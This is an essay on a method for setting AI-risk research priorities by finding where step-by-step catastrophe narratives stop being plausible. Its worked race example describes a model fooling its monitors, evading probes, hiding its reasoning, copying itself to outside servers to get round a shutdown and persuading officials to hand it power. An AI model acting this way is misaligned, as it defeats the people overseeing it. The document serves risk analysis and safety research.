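# Finding AI research priorities from the points where step-by-step catastrophe stories stop being plausible

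## What the method is and what it is meant to find

AI risk researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The outcomes that worry them most have never happened, so they can't examine past cases to find what failed. Some instead write *threat narratives*, which describe event by event how AI could lead to catastrophe, starting from the present. Each event is a *step*, and each step must happen for the next to happen.

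Threat narratives can also help researchers decide what to study. The writer starts from today and asks at each step what happens next, which produces a *forward chain*. A *stall* is a step where the writer, or a critic reading the draft, cannot say how or why the next event would follow. Someone using the method leaves the stall in the story and studies it as a research question, on the theory that where informed people cannot say what comes next, there is probably something that nobody knows yet.

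*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, describes a dilemma for a company whose AI system makes its research fifty times faster. Staff suspect that the system has aims of its own, but a rival is two months behind, and switching the system off would hand the rival the lead. In a catastrophe story built on this dilemma, the company keeps using the system and loses control. It is easy to believe that managers would talk themselves into carrying on, but much harder to explain how software in the company's own data centres would then reach a position that no government could reverse. A careful writer is likely to get stuck at that step.

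### How a narrative differs from a forecast and from a list

A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, while a threat narrative follows a single path, which makes probabilities hard to include. The AI Futures Project admits that it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). Government planners sometimes leave probabilities out on purpose, as in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which contains five narratives of the near future and treats estimates of their likelihood as out of scope.

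A chain of events can be believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Ten steps that each have a 90 per cent chance, given the one before, have about a 35 per cent chance of all happening. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, judged that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, was not likely to happen as told, though its basic elements were "all individually plausible". A forecaster should take that criticism seriously, but it doesn't help someone looking for stalls, which are gaps in the explanation rather than steps with low odds.

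Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling in the same way, into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk) to a harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue that estimates alone miss parts of the picture and that scenarios alone cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. A threat narrative is only scenario building, so a stall shows where an explanation is missing but not how much the gap matters.

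A third approach is to list risks or research topics. The International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly arranges research priorities by topic, under headings such as system evaluations, verification and loss-of-control risk assessment. A list covers many topics, and a reader can quickly check it for missing ones. But its entries are not steps in a sequence, so a reader can't look for the point where one fails to lead to the next. The heading "loss-of-control risk assessment", for example, names a field of work but doesn't give a researcher a specific question to start on, such as how a system inside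 one company's data centres would come to hold power that a state cannot take back.

The terms used in this area overlap. On LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion takes place, a "threat model" is a story of how a particular risk plays out. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wants it to explain both how people arrive at AGI and how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues use "threat modeling" more narrowly, for cases that usually involve an adversary who intends harm. A threat narrative may or may not include such an adversary.

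### Takeover, misuse and misalignment

Most of the stories describe one of two kinds of catastrophe. In a *takeover*, AI systems gain decisive power that people cannot take back. In *misuse*, people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order, as examples of the scale that counts as catastrophic.

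*Misalignment* is a cause, while the other two terms describe what happens. Many takeover stories begin with a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Misuse can happen without misalignment, because the system may do exactly what its user asks. The Government Office for Science puts both concerns under the heading "Security", which covers whether AI will stay controllable and act as intended, and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it.

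Takeover can be quick or slow. Chin uses the word only for the quick kind, in which one AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Chin treats separately a gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour until people lose their autonomy. This slow kind is also a takeover if people cannot take back the power they lose.

Chin also looks for a historical parallel to each risk. For biological weapons, the parallel is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. The attacks involved no modern AI, but the worry is that AI would make steps that people have already taken easier and cheaper. For takeover, the parallel is the Chilean coup of 1973, in which every conspirator was human. These parallels suggest why takeover is harder to narrate than misuse. A writer can take most steps of a misuse chain from the historical record but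 has to invent many steps of a takeover chain.

### Where the idea came from

In June 2021 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, held a two-day online workshop. They credited the idea to John Salvatier. In the announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), Kokotajlo asked participants to write plausible future histories, or "vignettes", then read each other's and "critique the implausible bits". He gave two sample objections. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In the other, he asked for more about why and how twenty nations in a story would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Both objections identify stalls, though the announcement doesn't use that term. In the first story an actor fails to react, and in the second a mechanism is missing.

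AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists the purposes of the wider effort that the workshop belonged to. The first is to find out whether people can turn their general claims about where AI is heading into believable, detailed stories, above all the claims that AI could cause extinction or that a proposed path would be safe. It is easy to believe that AI will escape human control, or that it won't, without having a specific story in mind. Someone who tries to write such a story and can't make it believable learns something about either the view or the limits of their own knowledge. The organisers also hoped to build better intuitions, notice themes that recur across stories, illustrate enough different futures to reduce bias, and keep a collection for others to use.

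None of those purposes is to produce research questions, and the project's procedure worked against doing so. Writers were to draft a vignette, ask for comments on its realism, revise, and repeat until "realism critiques subside". This yields a story with fewer holes, but someone who wants research questions needs a record of where the holes were before the author filled them. The project also stayed small. In October 2021, AI Impacts reported two small workshops, and a version of the page last updated in August 2022 still listed two.

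The method's best-known product is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which he wrote one year at a time, treating each finished year as given when he wrote the next. He explained that most stories are "written backwards" from an ending the author already has in mind, whereas reality runs from past to future. He also quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to produce a year-by-year trajectory and admitted, "I don't know how to write an internally consistent, plausible trajectory". Shlegeris made an exception for a ridiculously fast takeoff, meaning a very sudden jump in AI capability, so the difficulty applied to nearly his whole view of how AI might develop.

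Kokotajlo wrote that at numerous points in his own story the next event seemed implausible to him, but he could think of nothing better and moved on. His introduction does not say which points these were. He revealed the largest gap only later, in a follow-up comment. The story ends in 2026, and he explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 contained an AI takeover, which he stopped writing because he found the subject "difficult and confusing". Readers of the original saw only that the story ended a year early, not that it had stopped at the event that mattered most.

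Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of that scenario and so hardly a neutral judge, later called the vignette a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". That speaks well of Kokotajlo's forecasting, but accurate predictions can't show whether the places where he got stuck were the right places to do research.

Later organisers came closer to treating the stall as useful. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, a write-up from March 2024, describes participants who wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to artificial superintelligence and then revised it in groups of three. The hoped-for benefits included discovering that an abstract view is "hard to concretize" and that a subquestion matters more than the writer had thought. Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, and in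 general they found the writing more valuable than the discussion. This preference might mean that writers catch more than critics do, but it might also mean that people enjoy writing, and a question about time well spent does not measure what anyone discovered.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* is the closest published statement of the method, although the AI Futures Project applies it to policy plans rather than catastrophes. The group was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. While writing it, they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme for verification earlier in the scenario and changed their own policy priorities to match. This is a single,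 self-reported case, but it shows how writing out a chain of events can expose a point where the story stalls and lead to a new priority.

Four years after the first workshop, Chin wrote that researchers mostly described extinction risk from AI in vague terms, and still found a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how systems could get from their current capabilities to a catastrophic threat. Arguments for sudden takeover, in particular, tend to present it as the default result of building a superintelligence and leave out the physical pathway. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about misuse, writing that public scenarios concentrate on single domains such as cyberattacks or biological threats and usually cover only part of the path from hazard to harm.

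The complaint is a little too strong, since *AI 2027* had appeared five months before Chin's paper. It also applies to Chin's own work. Chin's outline for sudden takeover has a superintelligent AI as the hazard, the AI creating bioweapons and building drones as the event, and human extinction as the consequence. A flowchart fills in some of the steps between them, using a fictional scenario whose pathway, Chin concedes, some may find unrealistic. Chin gives each risk one pathway. If detailed chains are this rare, the method has few stories to examine, whether or not it is reliable, because a story has to be written before anyone can find where it stalls.

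### Two rival methods

An *endpoint-based method* starts with the final outcome and works backward to what it would require. The writer cannot stop a year before the catastrophe, as Kokotajlo did, but may arrange events to suit the ending, a risk he warned about.

A *two-axis method* crosses two major uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far countries cooperate, to make four contrasting scenarios. It is a form of scenario planning, which Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes as a group of methods for evaluating strategies under uncertainty. People mostly use the two-axis method to check whether a plan would work in more than one future.

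### Three tests of reliability

*Agreement* means that independent readers mark the same stalls. Suppose five people separately read the story of the company and its rival. One cannot see why the board would let the system keep running, another why the government stays out, and a third where the AI would get money, while the other two find every step plausible. Those marks reflect the readers more than the story, and a research agenda based on them would change depending on who read it.

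*Accuracy* means that the marked stalls are real unknowns, not just gaps in the reader's knowledge. The comments under *What 2026 looks like* show a failure of accuracy. Kokotajlo had mentioned that his story would probably have reached Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the sun, by about 2029. One commenter put the odds against this at 99.9999 per cent, because it would take "physics-breaking tech". Kokotajlo pointed to a paper that calculated how it could be done, and the commenter admitted to having underestimated what self-copying machines could do. Another reader then objected that the calculation violated the second law of thermodynamics by using mirrors to concentrate too much sunlight on one planet. Both critics had stopped at the physics, but a co-author of the paper replied that the calculation assumed no mirrors and that the main difficulty was logistical: working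 out how many of each machine to build at each moment.

*Coverage* means that the method does not miss important unknowns. It can fail within a story, when the writer skims over a step that needed study. The AI Futures Project calls this "illusory confidence", in which writers grow surer of their views because they have been concrete, but remain confused about the parts they glossed over. The group hopes outside reviewers will catch what the writer misses.

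However, reviewers can only find doubtful steps in stories that someone has written. *Slopworld 2035*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that takeover stories tend to assume AI becomes far smarter and more powerful than the best humans. It instead describes a future in which AI that is dumber than people ruins them through hype, overconfidence and greed. Reviewing the usual stories would not reveal the doubtful steps in this one. A commenter on *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, a thread on the same forum, argues that most of the probability of existential catastrophe lies in events that would not make a clear or intelligible story. The commenter quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate futures that would make a good film or novel. If the commenter is right, writing more stories would improve coverage only up to a point.

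## Writing the chain and marking the step that stalls

A writer drafts a forward chain one event at a time, checking that the people and institutions in it would behave as described, and then gives it to critics. When the critics doubt a step, the writer either repairs it or stops there and leaves the gap open.

### Building the draft

A threat narrative starts from the present, and the writer has to decide which current facts the story depends on. Starting there means the first steps can be based on data. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the events of 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AI in the story speeds up its own development, and the group warns that its forecast is much less grounded from then on. The group thought the pace that year could plausibly be about five times slower or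 faster than it forecast.

The group also runs a role-playing exercise based on the scenario, starting at a later point in the story, April 2027. By then a US company has built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains that this is the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The late start leaves more time for the doubtful events that follow, but players have to accept everything before April 2027, so they have little reason to look for stalls there.

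Each event should be small enough for a reader to doubt it. "AI takes over the economy" covers hundreds of decisions, so a critic has no specific one to dispute. "The board votes to let the model manage its own computing budget" describes one actor doing one thing. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* period by period, as Kokotajlo had written his 2021 story, until it reached an ending. It then discarded the whole draft and repeated the process.

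According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario should contain the hazard that starts the chain, the preconditions (circumstances that must already hold), and the intermediate events in causal order, including people's actions and the state of the technical systems. It should also cover the existing barriers and where each might hold or fail, and end with a definite harm. In the race example, the hazard is a powerful model whose aims its makers can't confirm, and one precondition is a rival two months behind. The barriers include the company's safety staff and the government, and the harm is a loss of control that people can't reverse.

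Safeguards are easy to leave out of a catastrophe story, because the story is shorter without them. Event tree analysis, a technique that Touzet and colleagues borrow from safety engineering, makes them harder to skip. The analyst starts from one event, asks at each safeguard whether it works, and traces what happens in either case. In their example, a developer releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. The analyst then asks whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the result ranges from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. A threat narrative follows only the branch that ends badly, but its writer should be able to explain why each safeguard on that branch failed.

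The AI Futures Project recommends asking after each event, "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" Asking what happens next keeps a writer from ending on a slogan. The group quotes the essayist Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI. If the United States wins, China might respond with a crash programme that will produce its own AGI within a year. The United States could spend that year sabotaging the Chinese programme, selling China a licence or simply enjoying the economic growth, and "win the race" doesn't specify which.

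The second half is about incentives. The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. One reader of the essay objected that this test "really goes out the window" with leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to the reader to follow ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that it uses equilibrium as a sanity check and doesn't claim the world is actually in it. If a plan works only when a major actor defies its own incentives, that counts against the plan, though the writer can answer by arguing that the actor probably will be irrational in the required way. This approach suits threat narratives well because catastrophes often involve people acting foolishly. The writer can include foolish actors but should explain why they act that way.

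The draft then goes to critics. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027*, and the group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The last prize sensibly improves coverage by paying people to write stories the group didn't think of. But none of the three clearly rewards critics for saying that they can't see how a step would happen and don't think the group can either, which is the most useful objection for someone looking for research questions.

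The writer should record such an objection before revising the draft, noting which step it concerns and what would answer it. If the repair relies on something people already know, the writer can make it and remove the mark, but the mark should stay if the repair requires invention. Kokotajlo admitted in *What 2026 looks like* that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted, and readers can't tell invented details from well-supported ones unless the writer labels them.

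Sometimes the critics run out of objections, which leaves a believable story, though not necessarily a likely one, and no research question.

### How a planned pause exposed missing technology

The best-documented stall is a lack of verification technology. The AI Futures Project reported it in October 2025, while drafting its scenario of a US-Chinese pause. It added a crash programme to the story and named it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American effort that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production.

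The gap the AI Futures Project found was real, but specialists already knew about it. Three months earlier, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) had concluded that countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would require somebody to build special-purpose hardware and install it in the data centres first. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also made verification a key part of an agreement led by the US and China, because the parties don't trust each other. The AI Futures Project learned that its own plan depended on other people's unfinished work. A literature search might also have shown this, though perhaps not vividly enough to change anyone's priorities.

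The finished scenario came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to get ready. This is an insider's estimate, since its author contributed some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) also comes from an interested party, a hardware firm building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips to check AI work by recomputing it. The question is now whether the technology can withstand an opponent, rather than whether it exists. Amodo describes a second test site, run by the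 startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results even when they are bad.

Fixing this stall exposed others. If inspectors can watch the declared data centres, a government that wants to cheat will look for chips outside them. The method should produce a list of the questions still open when the writing stops, and *Additional research for Plan A*, which the group posted the day after the scenario, comes close. It lists covert projects, verification, economics and American domestic governance among the areas that need more work. The website Algorism considers the plan the best blueprint anyone has published, but argues that its weakest link is human conduct, not technology.

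The story leaves a larger gap on purpose. Astral Codex Ten explains that America is wise and foresighted in it "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario intended to stress-test a policy can't assume the political transformation the policy depends on. He notes that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. The assumption is defensible in a recommendation, which is meant to show what would follow if a government adopted the plan. The same kind of assumption would ruin a threat narrative, because a writer who simply decides that the government will be foolish removes the step where it might have prevented the catastrophe.

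### Six kinds of stall

When critics say "I don't believe this", a writer looking for research questions needs to sort their objections by what would settle them. Six kinds of remedy cover most objections. The AI Futures Project instead sorts the weak points of policy proposals by what is wrong with them. Its list includes "applause lights", which are empty appeals to unobjectionable values, and bad analogies, such as assuming that retraining schemes will help workers when AI can also do the jobs they retrain for.

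Some steps depend on a missing fact, such as how many chips China could hide before agreeing to inspections. The AI Futures Project estimated that a competent effort starting a year ahead could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects. Researchers could narrow that range by tracing sales records or testing detection methods, so this is a research question.

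Other steps need a capability that nobody has yet shown. In March 2027 of *AI 2027*, the leading company's models stop reasoning in written text and use dense internal signals that people can't read. As far as *AI 2027* reports, no leading company had built this into its best models when the scenario was published. The step matters to the rest of the story. *AI 2027* concedes that if AI systems still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". A step like this also gives a research question, because researchers can try to build the capability or measure how close existing systems come. The mark can go out of date quickly, so the writer has to recheck it.

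A third objection is that an actor behaves against its own interests. In the group's 2040 scenario, a covert Chinese project has less than a 10 per cent chance of victory, so the group judges that China wouldn't find it worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, in which case China would gain by signing the agreement and cheating even if its covert project never wins. The usual remedy is to change what the actor does or give it a believable motive. The objection becomes a research question only when people who know the actor well disagree about what it would do.

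The writer may also have left out a defence. In *AI 2027*, outside testers find that a newly released model could guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. A careless writer might go straight from there to an attack, but the scenario makes the model's safeguards very hard to get round while it runs on the company's own servers, so terrorists would have to steal it first. Adding the missing defence is a rewrite, although the new version may raise a question worth studying, such as how long the safeguards would survive determined attackers.

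A story that contradicts itself also needs a rewrite. The planned pause, for example, required a robust agreement in a world without the means to verify it. But the repair depended on technology that didn't yet exist, so the group still had a capability to worry about after fixing the plot.

Finally, the writer may not know the subject. Another reader of the group's blog thought the group was good at "bits" but ignorant of "atoms", and called its forecast of full automation by 2031 laughable. The reader told the group to learn how things are made by talking to robot designers, semiconductor engineers and construction engineers, and to press them for timelines and bottlenecks. A writer should consult experts before calling anything a research question, because it's hard to tell something you don't know from something nobody knows. If the experts can't answer either, the mark stays and the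 question can be ranked against the others.

### What the writing costs

The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have several drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters for busy policymakers. It also doesn't show which details the argument depends on, so debate can get stuck on trivial ones. Critics looking for stalls will have the same trouble. They can test a doubtful detail by replacing it with a different one. If the next step still follows, the objection isn't important.

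The group thinks that some illusory confidence is unavoidable, but that a scenario still leaves people less confused than abstract argument does.

The AI Futures Project considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing scenarios. People rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and a writer who has spent months on one future can imagine it very easily. Yet even the writer's best guess may be unlikely, and a research group that anchors on it could spend years on a stall that occurs only in that story. The Project's answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branches. That takes a long time at the level of detail it prefers, since *AI 2040* took up most of the group's time for a year. But the group also thinks that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, and for finding stalls,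 ten one-page scenarios may well be more useful than one long story.

### The race example worked forward

The table below breaks the race example into six steps and marks a stall at each. The company, its rival and the two-month gap come from the AI Futures Project's dilemma, and *AI 2027* supplies many of the other details.

| Step | What the critic can't see | Kind of stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model speeds up research | How far extra AI labour helps when chips are scarce | Missing fact |
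| 2. Staff find suggestive evidence of misalignment | Why a model that can fool its monitors leaves traces | Contradiction, then a capability not yet shown |
| 3. Leaders continue because a rival is two months behind | Why they don't use part of their lead to investigate | Actor against its interests |
| 4. The government is told and does not stop them | Why nobody uses the power to shut the model down | Forgotten defence |
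| 5. Successors inherit the model's aims | How the model succeeds at something its makers failed to do | Capability not yet shown |
| 6. Nobody can withdraw their authority | How software in a data centre becomes impossible to switch off | Writer's ignorance, then a capability not yet shown |

The first step depends on how much AI labour speeds up research. In the AI Futures Project's story, the model has 300,000 copies in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person and better at AI research than any human. They make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that sceptics expect bottlenecks like this to prevent a rapid climb to superintelligence. If they are right, the company would lose less by switching the model off, and the dilemma would be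 milder from the start. Researchers can investigate this by measuring how much progress a team makes when it gains AI workers but no extra chips.

The evidence in the second step has to be strong enough to alarm the staff but too weak to settle the matter. The ambiguity is easy to believe. When the safety team in *AI 2027* tests an earlier model, the results fit a model that has absorbed its rules, one that will behave differently when circumstances change, and one that is plotting and waiting. But the later model has a good sense of how to look safe to the system overseeing it, so it shouldn't reveal itself. The writer can remove the contradiction by having the evidence come from probes, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. The step then depends on whether probes can catch a model that is trying to evade them, which is a question about capability that suits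 an experiment well.

The incentive test makes the third step, in which managers carry on under pressure, harder to accept. A rival two months behind, whose own research is slower, would need at least two months to catch up. The company could therefore stop for several weeks, investigate and still be ahead. The AI Futures Project's scenario offers only two choices, to push forward or to shut the model down. A writer could explain why the leaders don't pause by having them overestimate the rival, fear another theft or distrust their own staff. Any of these would work as a rewrite, but they all leave open how strong the evidence must be before leaders in this position will pause.

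*AI 2027* provides motives for the fourth step. The President's advisers argue that nationalising the company would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the White House believes it will lose catastrophically to China if it slows down. But officials and the company also agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres in case of suspicious activity. A draft in which the government hears the news and does nothing leaves out this defence. Another reader of the October 2025 essay pointed out that every scenario assumes, without saying so, who is allowed to decide and who can override whom. The writer should make this explicit by naming the official who could order a shutdown and explaining why the order never comes. The group itself expects major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027 in its story, so a passive government needs more explanation than an active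 one.

Readers can easily miss the problem with the fifth step. People failed to give the model the aims they wanted, so the model may well fail to do this with its successor. In *AI 2027*, the third-generation model makes some attempt to align the fourth with the company's rules, and it fails for much the same reasons as the employees, including that it can't judge success well enough. A more capable model might succeed, particularly if its aims are simpler to pass on than the company's rules. Researchers could test this on a small scale by letting one model shape another's training and checking which traits carry over.

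At the sixth step, the writer should first talk to people who run data centres and lawyers who know who can order one to close, since they may already know much of what looks mysterious here. In *AI 2027*, a safety team finds that a model might be able to get round a shutdown by breaking into other servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection, but nobody knows how well it would do over the following weeks. Even if the copies survived, a program hiding on stolen computers would still be far from holding power that a state can't take back. Chin suggests that published accounts are thin at this point because the discussion usually concentrates on preventing superintelligence or aligning it, which leaves less reason to describe what a misaligned one would physically do. A writer who still can't fill the gap after asking the experts should leave the chain unfinished and write down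 the question of how a model that people can switch off becomes one that they can't.

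## Turning a stall into a ranked research question

A writer who has finished a forward chain may have half a dozen stalls and the money to study one. To choose well, the writer has to put rough probabilities on the steps and ask how much each possible answer would change the probability of the whole story. The step that critics find hardest to believe may not be the best choice, because a step can be very unlikely but already well understood, in which case further study won't change the estimate much.

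### What one step does to the total

A shortened version of the race example has four steps. The company's leaders keep using the model (A), the government doesn't stop them (B), the model copies itself to outside computers without anyone noticing (C), and nobody manages to find and delete all the copies (D). The probability of the whole chain is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

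Every factor after the first is a *conditional probability*, the chance that a step happens given that all the earlier ones have. With made-up values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is 0.036.

The story stalls at C because a reader can't see how a closely watched model would get out. But suppose engineers have tested this hundreds of times in a sealed network, and the model escaped in about one run in ten, so they know how it happens and how often. Nobody has that kind of evidence about D. The 0.5 for D is the average of two opposite opinions. Half the experts think defenders would track down the copies by the computing power they use, and put D at 0.05. The other half think the copies would spread faster than anyone could delete them, and put it at 0.95.

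Because the four probabilities are multiplied together, changing any one of them changes the total by the same proportion, whether or not it is the smallest. Someone who wants to reduce the risk should therefore look for the step that is easiest to halve, which might be B if a law could name the official who orders a shutdown. Small probabilities have more room to rise, though. A can rise by a ninth at most, while C could rise tenfold. A new model that escaped every time would take the total from 3.6 to 36 per cent, so the engineers have to repeat their tests whenever the model changes.

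### The value of an answer

*Value of information* is how much learning the answer to a question would change someone's beliefs on average, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. A question scores low if the only answer that would change beliefs much is extremely unlikely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, uses this measure to compare questions about AI risk.

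The table applies the simplest version to the four steps. Each step has two possible values, both equally likely, and the last column shows how far learning the true one would move the 3.6 per cent estimate.

| Step | Estimate | True value | Total once known | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leaders continue | 0.9 | 0.85 or 0.95 | 3.4% or 3.8% | 0.2 points |
| B. Government doesn't intervene | 0.8 | 0.7 or 0.9 | 3.15% or 4.05% | 0.45 points |
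| C. Model escapes unnoticed | 0.1 | 0.08 or 0.12 | 2.88% or 4.32% | 0.72 points |
| D. Nobody can delete the copies | 0.5 | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.36% or 6.84% | 3.24 points |

The question about D is worth more than four times as much as the question about C, though readers would find C much harder to believe. A question's value depends on how uncertain the step's estimate is relative to its size. D could be up to 90 per cent higher or lower than its estimate, and C only 20 per cent. If the engineers had never run their tests and C could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19, the two questions would be about equally valuable.

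Decision theorists often apply a stricter test by asking whether the answer would change what anyone does. Suppose the company has promised to switch the model off if the risk of losing control exceeds 5 per cent. The current estimate is 3.6 per cent, so the company keeps the model running. An answer about D has an even chance of raising the estimate to 6.84 per cent and forcing a shutdown. No answer about A, B or C in the table would raise the total above 5 per cent, so by this test those three questions have no value for this decision.

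### Other routes to the same end

The four steps describe only one way for the company to lose control. Suppose a second story, in which the model stays where it is and persuades officials to hand it authority, has a 5 per cent chance and is independent of the first. The chance that at least one comes true is one minus the chance that both fail, or 1 − (0.964 × 0.95), which is about 8.4 per cent. A perfect way to delete hidden copies would prevent the first story but leave the 5 per cent risk from the second.

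The second route also changes how useful an answer about D is. With both routes counted, a reassuring answer lowers the total to 5.3 per cent and a worrying one raises it to 11.5 per cent. Both are above the threshold, so the company should switch the model off whatever the researchers find. The answer would still help the company decide which route to block first.

Nobody can list every route. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combine independent routes with the same formula and acknowledge that their models omit some. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem among others. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, many current methods may produce only lower bounds. A lower bound can help someone compare two safeguards,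 but it's a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

### Steps that rise and fall together

The chain formula is correct only with conditional probabilities, which people find hard to estimate. Suppose C and D both depend on how good the model is at hiding. There is a 0.5 probability that it hides well, in which case each step has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise, each has a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of each step is then 0.5, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the probability that both happen is actually 0.41. A model that has already escaped unnoticed is probably good at hiding, so once C has happened, the probability of D rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

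A longer chain has many more of these links to check. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters make ten pairs and ten parameters make 45. Most current models assume the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. But every link added to a model needs its own estimate, which may be as shaky as the step it is meant to correct.

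A link between steps can help someone choose what to study. A test of how well the model hides would change the probabilities of both C and D, taking their joint probability from 41 per cent to either 81 or 1 per cent. The model's ability to hide is therefore a better research question than C or D alone, but it isn't an event in the story, so a reader who checks each step for stalls could easily miss it.

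### The dispute over multiplying many stages

Some AI safety researchers distrust this kind of arithmetic altogether. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, revisited the forecast after Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's logic Trump then had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent, and he went on to win the nomination.

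Yudkowsky blames three habits for estimates like this. When people imagine the early stages happening, they don't revise their views enough. Someone who imagines Trump getting through four stages should also imagine having been badly wrong about him. People also overlook other possible ways to reach a stage. And they avoid assigning extreme probabilities to individual stages, so a sceptic can push any estimate towards zero by listing more stages.

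*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, illustrates the last habit with numbers. Suppose a claim with a true probability of 0.9 is split into two dozen parts. If each part is given a seemingly generous 0.95, the product is only 0.29. For the product to be 0.9, each part would need about 0.996, and few people feel entitled to be that sure of anything. The same trick can also make a claim look too likely. One character argues that AI will probably turn on people because two dozen things change once it becomes stronger than they are, and developers won't handle every change correctly at the first attempt. The other asks whether those are really two dozen separate problems.

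Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional and that he had wanted cryonics to succeed. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine properly that several surprising things have already happened. But he thought that breaking a question into stages makes people think each one through, and he noted that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something. This is a fair defence of the method where data exist, such as a shop's count of how many people reach the checkout, but nobody can collect such data for the steps of an AI takeover.

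Those who favour multiplying object that a vivid story makes it easy to overlook how many things have to happen. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus made this case by giving eight of the scenario's conditions a 5 per cent chance each, which he called generous. He treated them as independent for simplicity and got about 4 in 100 billion. That figure applies only to events unfolding exactly as described and on schedule. If one development came two years late, the scenario would be wrong but people could still lose control, and Marcus wrote that a late step moves the whole timeline back. His numbers also can't be used to rank the conditions, because he gave all eight the same probability.

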